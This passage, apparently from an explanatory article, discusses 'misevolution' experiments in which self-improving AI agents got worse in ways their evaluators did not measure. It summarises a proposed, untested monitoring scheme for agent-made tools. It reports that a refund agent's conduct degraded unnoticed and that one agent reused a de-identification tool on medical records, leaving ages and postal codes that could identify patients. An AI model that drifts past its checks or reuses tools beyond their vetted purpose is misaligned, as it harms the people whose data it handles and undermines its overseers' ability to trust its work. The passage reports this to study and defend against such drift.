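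The misevolution experiments raise a different difficulty. The refund agent didn't have to break into the rating system, and the workflow search used ordinary coding tests. Perfectly securing either evaluator wouldn't have changed the results, because neither measured what was getting worse. For tools, Shao and colleagues propose scanning each new one for flaws before the agent saves it, then having a second model check it whenever the agent reuses it for a new purpose. They haven't tested this. The second check matters because a tool that is safe for its original task can be unsafe for another. One agent, for instance, wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records, where it left in the ages and postal codes that could identify patients.
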